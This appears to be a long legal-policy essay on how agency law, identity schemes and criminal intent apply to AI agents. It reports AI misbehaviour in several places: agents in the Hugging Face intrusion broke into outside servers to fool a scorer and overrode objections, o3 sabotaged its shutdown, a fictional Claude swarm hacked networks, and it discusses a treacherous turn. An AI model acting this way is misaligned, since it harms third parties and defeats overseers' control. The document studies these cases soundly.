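Even if no program is legally an agent, the doctrines of agency law might still help us analyse AI agents. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, combines them with the economics of *principal-agent problems*, which studies the risks people take when they hand work to others. He finds four problems that carry over to AI agents: the agent has information the principal lacks, its instructions leave it discretion, it may not serve the principal's interests, and it may pass the work on. In his example, a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. This leaves open which websites the agent may use, when it must check with the user, and whether it can hire other agents.

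All four appear in the flight example, where the traveller never learns that a $290 ticket existed. They also help describe the break-in at Hugging Face, where the agents took work assignments from one another though no principal had permitted any of them to appoint a subagent. Agency law has a name for that problem, which is an advantage over calling the board a "swarm".

Kolt is more doubtful about the usual remedies. Employers use incentives, monitoring and enforcement to get their staff to do well and not cheat. He argues that all three may fail with AI agents, which make decisions that people can't interpret and act at great speed and scale. He concludes that lawmakers and engineers need to build new legal and technical infrastructure.

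Desai, a professor of business law, and Riedl, a computer scientist, are more optimistic. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026), they treat agency law as a "specification of harms to avoid" and look for ways to engineer systems that avoid those harms. Developers already train models to fill gaps in an instruction sensibly, which resembles what implied authority requires of a person. But computer scientists usually picture an agent as having a relationship only with the programmer or user who gives it an objective. Desai and Riedl find that this picture omits loyalty and third parties.

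Developers commonly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. In Riedl and Desai's main example, a user wants an item for less than $500, and the AI agent finds it at $425 and at $450. It buys the more expensive one because its company has a deal with that seller. The agent has been helpful, and the user sees no harm because the price was within her limit. A human who did this would have breached the duty of loyalty. The instruction to favour the seller could be in the *system prompt*, the standing text that a company adds to a model's input and that users usually don't see. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's published rules for its models, which Riedl and Desai cite, ranked platform and developer instructions above the user's. A model that followed this order could be disloyal to the user by design.

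The missing third party could be a restaurant that takes a booking from an AI agent without learning whom the table is for or whether anyone will come. Riedl and Desai propose training models to disclose their principals and to be loyal to their users. The disclosure proposal seems sound. Training for loyalty will protect users less if a company can override it with one line of standing instructions, so the duty of loyalty would have to bind the company as well.

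They disagree with Kolt about monitoring because they think software could be easier to monitor than people. The Hugging Face attack supports both views. The agents left a far fuller record than human employees do, but METR's investigators couldn't get through it without help.

Desai and Riedl also rely on *APIs*, the fixed channels through which programs exchange requests. A seller's API can require an identity and a valid payment, so an AI agent that tries to spend more than the card allows will fail. This works well in commerce, where the seller wants to know who is paying. But an API only limits agents that use it. The agent that opened the Medicare portal in June wasn't trying to buy anything, and it got in by a route the agency had never offered.

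### Penalties, and the company behind the agent

Much of agency law works because agents have something to lose. The human travel agent could lose his commission or licence, or go to prison if he stole from his clients. Software has no money or career to lose, and it never agreed to the terms. Its developer can retrain it or switch it off, which may well change what it does next. But the traveller can't order either, and the company that can do so also took the commission.

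Agency law has no settled place for that company. It usually involves a principal, an agent and a third party, but an AI agent also has a developer and perhaps a separate deployer. Either can bias every user's purchases at once, which a dishonest travel agent can't do.

The obvious solution is to treat the company as the agent and the software as its tool. Companies are legal persons that can agree to terms, hold money and defend a lawsuit, and a travel agency that employs clerks already works this way. The traveller could then claim her $30 from the company. Its terms of service might deny that it is anyone's agent, but under the Restatement that label doesn't decide whether it is one. Control is harder to establish, because she can tell the software where she wants to fly but has no say in how the company trains it or whose commissions it accepts.

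Cases in which nobody was bribed are harder still. Riedl and Desai also describe an AI agent that pays more than it needs to because its training left it with a preference for sellers who oppose animal cruelty. The user loses money, but neither company gains anything, and both may be unaware of the preference. Even so, treating the company as the legal agent seems more promising than treating the software as one, because the company can carry out an agent's duties.

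Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, objects that agency law stops helping when AI systems are at their most autonomous and opaque. Authority depends on how an agent reasonably understood its instructions, and control depends on whether the principal could correct it. If an AI agent sets its own subgoals and nobody can tell why, a court may be unable to determine either. The flight purchase doesn't raise this problem, because someone can read the log of a single transaction. It is much harder to say what OpenAI had authorised its 700 agents to do by the third day of the attack.

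One reply is that agency law can apply by degrees. It has covered both the clerk who posts a letter and the ship's captain who spent months out of the owner's reach, and it gave the captain far more discretion. A court could likewise treat a closely supervised AI agent as a tool, and expect more loyalty and better records from the company behind an agent that works alone for a week. This reply handles autonomy well but opacity less well, because applying the law by degrees doesn't produce evidence that nobody has. A ship's owner could question the captain when he came home, and a captain who lied risked his livelihood.

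### What courts have done with the idea

In the best-known case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could claim the discount after he had travelled. Air Canada's policy didn't allow this, and the airline refused to pay. Before the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, it argued that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was just part of the website and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages for negligent misrepresentation.

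The airline's argument was poor agency law, because a principal is generally liable for what its agent tells customers within the agent's authority. Calling the chatbot an agent shouldn't have helped the airline. The tribunal reached the right result without deciding what a chatbot is. Its decisions don't bind other courts, and a chatbot that misstates a policy is very different from an AI agent that spends someone's money.

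In the American case *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley says that more than a hundred employers rejected him through Workday's applicant-screening software, and that the software discriminated against him for his race, age and disability. Workday replied that it wasn't his employer. In July 2024, a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, let his main claims go ahead on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. American discrimination statutes cover an employer's agents, and Mobley alleged that employers had handed Workday a traditional part of their job, rejecting applicants. In May 2025, she allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. She did not decide in either ruling whether the software discriminates.

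Here the agent is Workday, as in the repair described above, and the software's part in the decisions is evidence that the employers delegated something. The judge also refused to distinguish between software and human decision-makers, because doing so could make the discrimination laws largely ineffective. But she was interpreting the word "agent" in those statutes, so the ruling gives little guidance on whether Workday owes the employers loyalty, and it probably wouldn't help a traveller with the wrong ticket.

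*Amazon v. Perplexity* comes closest to the flight example. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional Assistant that can shop for its user. The Assistant sends screenshots of the browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back directions for moving around the site. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law of 1986, and a similar California law. According to Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest*, Perplexity compared the Assistant to a browser that fills in an address for its user, while Amazon argued that Perplexity was directing the Assistant and that its acts were therefore Perplexity's.

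In March 2026, a district judge sided with Amazon and ordered Perplexity to stop, but stays kept the order from taking effect, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case in June. One judge said that much of it "turns on the proper analogy". He suggested that the user might be giving Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then uses to enter Amazon's computers, Stockopedia reports.

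The court chose another analogy. On 4 August, it cancelled the order, holding that the user is the one who "accesses" Amazon. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes its reason: the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The court was also worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. It kept the ruling narrow and left open whether Perplexity might be liable for the Assistant's actions under other law, such as the law of torts. (Who can be guilty of hacking when no person meant to break in is a separate question.)

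This is close to the Restatement's view of programs as instruments, and it has the same drawback for the user. Eric Goldman, who added comments to McCarthy's post, asks what the ruling means for Perplexity's users, since Amazon can still restrict them through its terms of service. He also notes that a company that does too much to assist its software may cross an "undefined and currently invisible line" and become the one who acts.

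Where that line falls seems to depend on engineering, which is a fragile basis for deciding who acted. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* stresses that, on the facts before the court, Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. If the browser ran on Perplexity's machines instead, the user might notice no difference, but the court would lose its main reason for naming her as the actor.

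The appeals court left its ruling in Amazon's case against Perplexity in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint, claiming that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicts something Perplexity told the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). In the latest ruling, at the start of December, the district judge dismissed part of the amended lawsuit but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026). The legal answer to who accessed Amazon may therefore differ between laptops and phones.

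### Senator Warner's bill

A legislature could also write the duties of an agent into a statute without waiting for the courts. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, published a draft bill that does so in June 2026 and introduced the bill on 21 July. The June draft, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), would give people the right to appoint a "custodial user agent", software that a user expressly authorises to deal with a large online platform on their behalf, within limits and with permission the user can withdraw. Platforms with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in a month would have to give these agents access on the same terms as the user. This would largely settle Amazon's dispute with Perplexity in favour of AI agents that meet the bill's conditions.

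The companies that offer such agents would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The duties in the draft track the common law closely. A custodial user agent

- must not act for its own benefit to the user's detriment, cause her reasonably foreseeable harm, or go against her directions or reasonable expectations;
- must use the care and skill of an ordinarily prudent person in a similar position;
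- must keep real-time records of what it does for her and show them to her if she asks;
- must not pass its authority to another company's agent unless she has specifically agreed, and that agent then has the same duties;
- must protect her data and not use it for advertising.

No one can waive these duties by contract or by clicking to consent. This rule is stricter than the common law, which lets a principal agree to her agent taking a commission.

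Oddly, the draft places these duties on the software. Read literally, the rule against self-dealing covers a purchase that benefits "the custodial user agent", but in the flight example the commission goes to the developer, not the software. The traveller would have to rely on the neighbouring rules about harm and reasonable expectations, which probably cover a $30 overpayment. The provider has its own duty to take reasonable measures to make its agents comply, and the draft attributes their violations to it where there is "a pattern or practice", so one dishonest purchase might not be enough. The draft also lists the custodial user agent among those who may file a complaint with the FTC, which implies that software can be wronged. A simpler text would put the duty of loyalty on the provider and forbid it to profit at the user's expense.

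The bill is pending before the Senate's commerce committee. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, notes that the bill doesn't address when an AI agent can legally bind its user, or who bears the loss when one acts without authorisation. Agency law has dealt with both questions for centuries, and they are the ones the traveller most needs answered. Under the bill she could complain to the FTC about the commission, and the FTC could fine the company, but she might still have to pay for a ticket she had told the software not to buy.

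## Which system acted: identifying and counting AI agents

Agency law assumes that people can tell which agent acted. If a human travel agent overspends, the traveller knows the agent's name and a court can summon him. The name is useful because it identifies a particular human body, which is in one place at a time, carries one set of memories, and will probably still exist when the case comes to trial.

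Software has no body by which to identify or count it. A company can copy an agent halfway through a task, creating two instances that share a history up to that point and have different ones afterwards. One agent can split a job among twenty copies, merge their results and end them all within minutes. The hardware can't serve as a body either, because successive steps of one conversation may run on machines in New York, Texas and California, and each machine may be handling many other conversations at the same time.

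A name does little to identify which AI system acted, because many copies can share one name and any program can use the name Claude. According to the IETF's *AID-1* (2026), a working draft and not an internet standard, model names and access credentials don't by themselves establish an agent's identity or the authority it acts under.

### The house that broke into a defence contractor's network

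*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a fictional case set in 2030, in which a man lets Claude improve his slow home internet. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself. Some of them consult a service that runs on GPT-7, and a group of cheap Qwen agents examines his router and the access points nearby. Alexa, which runs the house, coordinates the work. Three months later, two FBI agents come to his door because his network has been using other people's connections, including a defence contractor's, partly by entering default passwords.

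He asks Claude to investigate, and Claude finds that the Qwen agents had consulted MeshBoost, a mapping service with its own AI agents. Something calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" had approved one of the routes, but nobody admits to running it. The Qwen agents stopped running months ago.

A sensible person could count anywhere from one to several dozen AI actors in the story. The eighteen Claudes might be one agent, since they began as identical copies, or eighteen, since each had its own task and memory. The GPT-7 programs come from a different company but worked so closely with the Claudes that they might belong to the same agent. The Qwens may be too simple to count as more than tools.

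The story is invented, but victims already face a simpler version of the problem. When Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in, it didn't know whose agents had done it.

### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues divide the problem in two. *Thin identity* ties each action of an AI system to a human principal. A car's number plate does something similar, because it leads the police to the registered owner whoever was driving. *Thick identity* sorts AI systems into lasting units, each with its own coherent set of goals. They argue that the law needs both:

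1. People can prevent some of the harm that AI agents do, by training, choosing or supervising them better.
2. The law can make people do this only if it can trace a harmful act to the right person. So it needs thin identity.
3. People can't prevent all of the harm. Agents' goals differ somewhat from those of their users and developers, and agents make many decisions that nobody reviews.
4. Where people couldn't reasonably have prevented a harm, making them pay for it deters nothing.
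5. The law therefore has to give the agents themselves a reason to avoid such harm. It can do so because a system that pursues goals will change course when its course becomes costly.
6. A penalty deters an agent only if it sets back that agent's own goals. So the law has to tell agents apart by their goals, which requires thick identity.

The first two steps are hard to dispute. To support the next two, Arbel and colleagues imagine a Walmart employee who kills several people. Perhaps Walmart should have screened him better, but it would be perverse if the law could hold only Walmart responsible and not the employee, who could have prevented the killings by not committing them.

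The fourth step is the weakest. A company that has to pay even when it was careful still has a reason to develop safer models or run fewer agents. The step also covers fewer cases than it seems to. No human directed the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI had a monitoring system that it wasn't running on those tests, so this harm largely belongs under the first step.

Some evidence supports the fifth step. Agents already look for another route when one is blocked or slow, and Arbel and colleagues have put a simulation online in which language models change their behaviour as the legal payoffs change. It is encouraging that a model takes account of a stated penalty in a simulation, but we can infer little from this about how it would respond to a real one. The agents in July also responded to an expected penalty, but by looking for a way to fool the scorer.

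The last step depends on a story about identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever Betty does something wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't change what Betty does. But suppose each twin is happy as long as either of them gets what she wants. Anna will gladly confess to Betty's wrongs and give her own savings to Betty before a court can seize them. The law has to treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second.

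Copies of a model could resemble either pair. A copy's goal may be for the user to get help from anyone, or to be the one who helps. Arbel and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when told in the instructions that the computer held their only copy. This suggests some models treat another copy's survival as partly their own, although the added sentence may just have prompted them to act out a familiar story.

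Companies already make decisions that depend on how we identify an AI agent. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its models (the numbers that training produces), partly because models sometimes try to avoid shutdown. The promise can reassure an agent only if saving the weights preserves that agent.

### Candidates for the agent

Philosophers have proposed several units for counting AI agents. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) compares most of them to work out where a mind would be if language models had minds, but a court may need a different unit.

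The simplest candidate for the agent is the model's *weights*, which would make one trained model one agent however many copies run. But weights do nothing until a computer runs them, and the same weights can behave like a patient tutor in one conversation and a burglar in another. A *physical instance*, the hardware that runs the model during some period, has a particular location, but it fails as a candidate because a task can move between machines and one machine can serve many tasks.

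A *virtual instance* is the model at work on a single task or conversation, wherever the computing happens. Beckmann and Butlin think this is the best of the established candidates because the model's stored internal results, as well as the transcript, connect the parts of a conversation. The model stores these results as it processes each word and uses them for later words. In one experiment, Claude had to write a line to rhyme with "grab it". Its internal activity represented the word "rabbit" before it began the line, and this plan shaped the words leading up to "rabbit".

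When a service switches models in the middle of a conversation, the new model gets the transcript but not the stored results, so it has to compute its own and may settle on a different rhyme. Beckmann and Butlin therefore count two minds. The philosopher David Chalmers, who cares more about what the user would regard as one partner, counts a single "thread".

Douglas and colleagues (2026) distinguished six ways to draw the boundary of an AI "self", as Loi reports in *This Is So Claude!* (2026). One is the *scaffolded system*, which is the model together with its scaffold. This boundary suits agents well, since a model without tools can't break into anything. But tools can be shared, and then it is unclear where one system stops and the next begins.

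### Personas

The remaining candidate is the *persona*, a stable character with its own values and traits that a model can adopt. The case for it comes from research on *persona vectors*. A model's internal activity at any moment is a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A persona vector is a direction in that space along which a trait, such as flattery or malice, grows stronger. Researchers can measure how far a model's activity has moved in that direction, and can shift it either way to change the model's behavior.

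Researchers found some of these directions while trying to explain why a model they had trained to write insecure computer code had unexpectedly begun to express hostility to humans and give dangerous advice on unrelated subjects. Training on secure code had no such effect. The insecure-code training probably moved the model along an existing "evil" direction because this was easier than teaching it a narrow habit.

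Another group asked three models to play 275 characters, such as a librarian, a ghost and a demon, and recorded their internal activity. Four directions were enough to account for 70% of the variation in that activity in Google's Gemma 2 27B, eight in Qwen 3 32B and nineteen in Llama 3.3 70B. The most important direction ran from the ordinary helpful assistant to stranger characters.

Beckmann and Butlin also ran a small experiment on a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had gradually come to describe itself as conscious. They left the transcript unchanged but shifted the results the model had stored for its own earlier words by about 15% along the assistant direction. They then asked "who are you?" ten times. The unaltered model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", and the altered one always called itself a "language model". So the character seems to persist partly because the model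 draws on its own past activity.

They derive two ways of counting minds from this research. On the *instance-persona view*, a mind is the part of one virtual instance that stays in one character, so a conversation contains two minds if the character changes halfway. On the *model-persona view*, a mind consists of the mechanisms in a model that produce one character, so the helpful assistant is the same mind in every conversation where that model produces it.

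Both views work best if characters occupy separate regions of the space, with boundaries between them. The model-persona view almost requires this. Beckmann and Butlin find partial evidence for three regions: the assistant, the evil character and the one that claims to be conscious. But they call their own experiments preliminary, and the study of 275 roles is the only one of its kind and used much smaller models than those companies now run as agents.

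Even if the regions exist, a shared character may not make two things one agent. Loi compares recognising Claude's manner to recognising David Gilmour's style in a guitar solo. A good imitator can play in that style without being Gilmour. For the same reason, a court would be right to hesitate before treating two systems with the same character as one agent, since it doesn't convict one careless driver of what another did.

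### Counting the attackers at Hugging Face

The candidates give very different totals for the July attack, assuming that each of METR's roughly 700 attacking agents was one instance.

| Candidate | What counts as one agent | Attackers in July |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | one trained model | two, or very few more |
| Physical instance | the hardware running a model for some period | unknown |
| Virtual instance | one model at work on one task | about 700 |
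| Instance-persona | a stretch of one instance's work in one character | about 700 or more |
| Model-persona | one character, wherever one model adopts it | at least two |
| Scaffolded system | a model with its tools, memory and instructions | about 700, or one if the shared message board joins them |

If we count agents by their weights, a single research model carried out nearly the whole attack. But some agents stayed out, and at least a few of them probably ran on the same model, so we would have to say, oddly, that one agent both carried out the attack and refused to take part. The weights still matter to the developer, who can retrain or withdraw them and so change every copy.

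Virtual instances are more useful to an investigator. METR could trace work assignments back to a single instance, and we could not say so if we counted all the copies as one agent.

The persona views are harder to apply. One agent dropped its objection to the attack after another posted "GO". On the instance-persona view, this was two agents if its internal activity moved from one region to another, and one agent if it merely changed its mind. We can't tell which happened from the transcripts, because they record only the text the agents produced.

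Arbel and colleagues would count agents by their goals, but the evidence here is mixed. Each agent had its own flag to fetch, which suggests 700. But many worked on a common project to understand the scorer, and some ran experiments that could ruin their own chances. This suggests a smaller number of larger units, though nobody can say how many.

Perhaps the right way to count AI agents depends on the purpose of the count. A library counts copies of a novel and a prize jury counts novels, and neither is mistaken. Beckmann and Butlin also allow that there may be no single correct answer. Choosing a count to suit the purpose works well enough for recalling a faulty model or tracing a message, but not for punishing an agent, because a penalty has to fall on something whose behaviour it will change.

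### IDs and registries

Thin identity is easier to provide. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues (2024) propose giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, such as a particular chat session. They compare this to identifying a particular Boeing 747, which also leads to information about other aircraft of the same type. An instance's ID could likewise lead to information about similar instances, so the scheme doesn't have to settle which of them is "the" agent.

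The proposal to give AI systems IDs addresses practical problems. Someone dealing with an AI system may be unable to check whether it has a safety certificate. An investigator may not know whom to investigate after an incident, and people may not know whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning system. Chan and colleagues think IDs are most warranted where a system could have a large effect on the world, for example by moving money or contacting real people.

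If every request had carried an ID, Hugging Face might have identified OpenAI within minutes. But the agents were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers, and an intruder has little reason to attach its ID. A website can reject requests that lack an ID, but this protects it only at the entry points it knows about.

In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that existing technical protocols can establish that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it. To connect identification to legal authority, they propose a registry that would link each AI system to one or more identified legal persons, which can be people or companies. (Senator Warner's bill would register the companies that provide agents.) Software would check each act against machine-readable legal terms as the agent acted, and a "legal kill switch"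 could revoke the agent's authority.

Revoking an agent's authority is useful where others check for it. A bank can refuse a payment from an agent whose authority has been revoked, but the agent can keep running, just as an unlicensed driver can still drive. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework as one of its limits and empirical validation as an open question. They also designed the architecture, so their claim that economies can't function without something like it needs independent support.

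### The A-corp

Neither scheme provides thick identity. To provide it, Arbel and colleagues propose the *algorithmic corporation*, or A-corp, a company that people own and AI systems run. Like other companies, it would be a legal person, able to own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name.

An A-corp acts through a digital certificate. Its human owner, whose name is on record, hands control of the certificate to an AI manager. The manager can issue limited permissions, called tokens, to other AI systems. In the home-network story, one copy of Claude might get a token to inspect the network settings but not change them, while another could get one to spend up to $100. A seller would check the token against a public registry in a fraction of a second. The seller wouldn't need to know whether it was dealing with the same agent as yesterday, because whatever an agent does with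 the certificate is legally the company's act, even if a subagent disobeyed its instructions.

This would provide thin identity in ordinary commerce and avoid many of the disputes about authority that agency law has to resolve. It works less well for the crime in the story. An agent doesn't need a certificate to log in to a router that accepts a default password, and Arbel and colleagues write that without the certificate the A-corp has legally "done nothing". An AI manager might therefore prefer to break the law without one. They propose requiring AI agents that act in public to belong to an A-corp, making businesses check, and punishing those that don't. That should discourage shops from serving unregistered agents, but an agent that breaks into a system doesn't need a business to serve it.

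The A-corp's property is what is supposed to turn a crowd of AI systems into a stable actor:

1. Whatever an AI agent's goals are, it needs resources to reach them, above all computing power, without which it can't run at all.
2. The A-corp holds those resources, and whoever controls the certificate decides how to spend them.
3. A manager that gives wide powers to an AI system with other goals will see the resources go to those goals. So it will give wide powers only to systems that share its own.
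4. Some managers will misjudge this, and their A-corps will run out of money and close.
5. The A-corps that survive will be those whose controlling systems pull in the same direction.
6. Such an A-corp will avoid breaking the law, because damages would cost it resources that it needs for its goals.

Suppose one copy of Claude is told to book a flight to Istanbul and controls an A-corp's money. Another copy, told to book a flight to Copenhagen, asks for access. The first might let the second research taxis to the airport, and trust it with more if that goes well. Human founders treat new employees much the same way. The scheme is appealing because no official has to identify either copy's goals or count the copies.

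The A-corp is an ingenious idea, but nobody has tried it. Its certificates use technology that already secures websites and company software, and Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise some legal entities that software helps to govern. The economics, however, are untested. An agent whose task ends in twenty minutes may have no incentive to keep the company able to pay for computing next month. A manager may also be unable to tell which other systems share its goals. In that case, the scheme depends on bad A-corps failing, and they may do a lot of damage first.

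Agents can also steal resources. At Hugging Face they ran their code on someone else's servers, so an agent's computing power doesn't always depend on what its company owns. Competition wouldn't necessarily remove an A-corp that steals, since it will do better than an honest one if it doesn't get caught.

Another difficulty is that an A-corp's profits belong to a person, who can take them out and close the company. Arbel and colleagues admit in a footnote that an owner won't naturally want to spend money on an AI's private goals. They suggest that the owner of a successful A-corp might still find it worthwhile to pay its AI systems a kind of salary by letting them use some of the company's assets. Without such a salary, it's unclear why the systems in charge would treat the company's losses as their own.

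### Three objections

Penalties work on people because people fear them and dislike losing what they have. Software may do neither, but Arbel and colleagues argue that their scheme depends only on how software behaves. They use words like "want" to predict what a system will do, and a system that reliably steers towards an outcome will avoid whatever prevents it, whether or not it feels anything. This is a good answer to the objection that the scheme treats software as if it had human feelings. But the scheme therefore relies on the prediction that agents will protect a company's assets over months or years, which still needs evidence.

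AI safety researchers worry about a *treacherous turn*, in which an AI system behaves well until it is powerful enough not to have to. An A-corp could give such a system the money it needs. Arbel and colleagues answer that the system would seek resources anyway, and that it's better if it does so through a registered company whose assets a court can seize. They also argue that a legal way to pursue its goals would make rebellion less attractive, and that other A-corps that profit from a stable order would have reason to resist a rebel. They don't claim that this would solve the whole problem.

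The weakness in this reply is that a treacherous system would wait until seizing its assets no longer mattered. The other A-corps might not help much either if most of them ran on the same few models. In July, most of the established agents on the message board joined the attack instead of resisting it. Arbel and colleagues mention that the law could require developers to train models in different ways so that the models don't all have the same goals, but they offer this as an answer to a different objection.

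One objection is that A-corps could grow rich enough to form an AI oligarchy and gradually push people out of the economy. Arbel and colleagues reply that if AI does much of the world's work, then without A-corps the profits may go to the few companies that build the models. Governments could tax A-corps and give the money to people who lose their jobs, or to everyone. People would still have the vote, and could ban AI from critical industries or limit how large an A-corp may grow until it has a good record.

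The comparison with the present is fair, and these policies are all possible, but they depend on governments remaining able to tax and restrain companies that own much of the economy. Ordinary corporations already lobby against such laws, and an A-corp that pursued its goals competently would probably do the same.

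## Intention and responsibility when no person meant the harm

Finding out which agent broke into a computer doesn't establish that anyone committed a crime. Most serious crimes require both a forbidden act and a blameworthy state of mind, which lawyers call the *mental element* or *mens rea* (Latin for "guilty mind"). A man who takes someone else's umbrella home from a restaurant does the same thing as a thief, but he isn't one if he thought the umbrella was his.

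Investigators know a great deal about what the agents did to Hugging Face in July 2026. The mental element is harder to establish, because OpenAI's staff apparently didn't want the attack and the agents that carried it out may not have minds.

### Four states of mind

Many American criminal statutes follow the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published in 1962. Suppose a man burns garden waste on a windy day and the fire destroys his neighbour's shed. Under the Code, he acted

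- *purposely* if he lit the fire in order to destroy the shed;
- *knowingly* if he only wanted to get rid of the waste but was practically certain that the shed would burn;
- *recklessly* if he was aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk to the shed and lit the fire anyway;
- *negligently* if the risk never crossed his mind but should have.

Recklessness and negligence also require a gross departure from how a reasonable person would have behaved, so a small lapse isn't a crime. Purpose, knowledge and recklessness depend on what the man was actually thinking, while negligence is an *objective* standard that depends on what a reasonable person in his place would have noticed. The neighbour can also sue him for the price of the shed, and ordinary carelessness is enough for that.

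### The hacking statute and the break-in at Hugging Face

The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026), a human who knowingly exploited an unknown weakness to get into another organisation's systems would certainly have broken it. The Act punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it. It also punishes intruders who recklessly cause damage, and another provision covers damage caused by intruders whatever their state of mind about the damage.

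All of these provisions require the intruder to have intended the access. Recklessness matters only for the damage done by someone who meant to get in. In the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who’s legally responsible?*, Michael Zweiback, a former federal prosecutor, says the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that was "reckless in the way that it tests its AI agents". Reckless testing alone isn't a crime under these provisions of the CFAA, though he may have had other laws in mind.

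Justice Department policy also requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew at the time the facts that made the access unauthorised (Johnson 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier asks why nobody is charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. He compares the attack to the Morris worm, "also an experiment that escaped the lab". Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program in 1988 that spread across the early internet and crashed thousands of computers. He hadn't meant to crash them, but an appeals court upheld his conviction because he had meant his program to enter computers he had no right to use, and the Act didn't require him to intend the damage. The two cases differ because Morris wrote his program to break into other people's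 machines, whereas OpenAI meant its agents to break into practice targets inside a sealed test.

Nobody at OpenAI seems to have acted purposely, then, or to have been practically certain that the agents would attack an outside company. Recklessness is harder to rule out. The team that noticed forbidden activity in May and the people who dealt with the outage in July were each aware of only part of the risk. In 1987, an American appeals court allowed a jury to combine what a bank's employees knew and treat it all as the bank's knowledge. Other courts have been wary of this approach, and combining knowledge can't create an intention that no employee had. Negligence is much easier to argue, since OpenAI had a monitoring system and wasn't running it, but negligent access isn't a crime under the Act.

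Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specialises in AI governance, told Johnson that only the first company could plausibly say it didn't know its agents might do this. After a second, third or fourth incident, he thinks, another would be "at a minimum knowing". There have been several. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) mentions three organisations whose systems Anthropic's models entered during tests, and Meta and Google later disclosed hacks of their own. But knowing that an agent can break in is different from knowing that it will. A bus company knows that some of its drivers will eventually have accidents, and we don't say that it knowingly injures people. Kajunju's argument is a better case for recklessness, which the Act doesn't punish unless someone meant to get in.

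#### The agents' own state of mind

The agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical, which would be damning evidence against a person. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published accounts would make them read like an indictment with a confession attached.

An American company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits in the course of their work, as long as the employee acts at least partly for the company's benefit. Courts attribute the employee's state of mind to the company. It is therefore odd, as Ohm's comparison suggests, that OpenAI might face charges if it had hired people to do the work but may not because it used software.

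The comparison isn't perfect, though. On METR's reading, the agents were trying to fool OpenAI's own scorer, and a court might decide that an employee who broke the law to cheat his employer hadn't acted for its benefit. Treating software's intention as a company's would also be a large step. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, expects that an agent's intentions would be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies."

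Prosecutors seem to agree. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he wouldn't rely on the CFAA as it stands. Kash Patel, the director of the FBI, suggested to Congress that the bureau would pursue people who create rogue models to commit crimes. A presidential order of June 2026 directs prosecutors to prioritize people who use AI agents for criminal ends, according to Baker McKenzie's *Legal accountability for AI agents* (2026). Neither Patel's approach nor the order covers a company that has lawful aims but is careless.

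The difficulty extends beyond the United States. In *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya sees a possible gap in a 1990 British statute, because it's unclear whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that causes such harm should be an offence.

### Risky agents without intentions

If intention is so hard to find in AI systems, perhaps the law should stop looking for it. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, two law professors at Yale, proposed this in a 2024 essay, *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*.

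1. In many areas of law, liability depends on what someone intended or knew.
2. Present AI systems don't have intentions in the way that people do.
3. If courts apply these rules unchanged, a company could escape liability by using software where it once used people.
4. People shouldn't be able to lower their duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI system.
5. The law should therefore judge an AI system's behaviour by objective standards.
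6. An AI system isn't a responsible party itself, so the people and companies that design, deploy and use it have to meet those standards.

Under an objective standard, a court can presume that someone intended the foreseeable consequences of what he did, ask whether he took reasonable care, or impose *strict liability*, which makes him pay even if he was careful.

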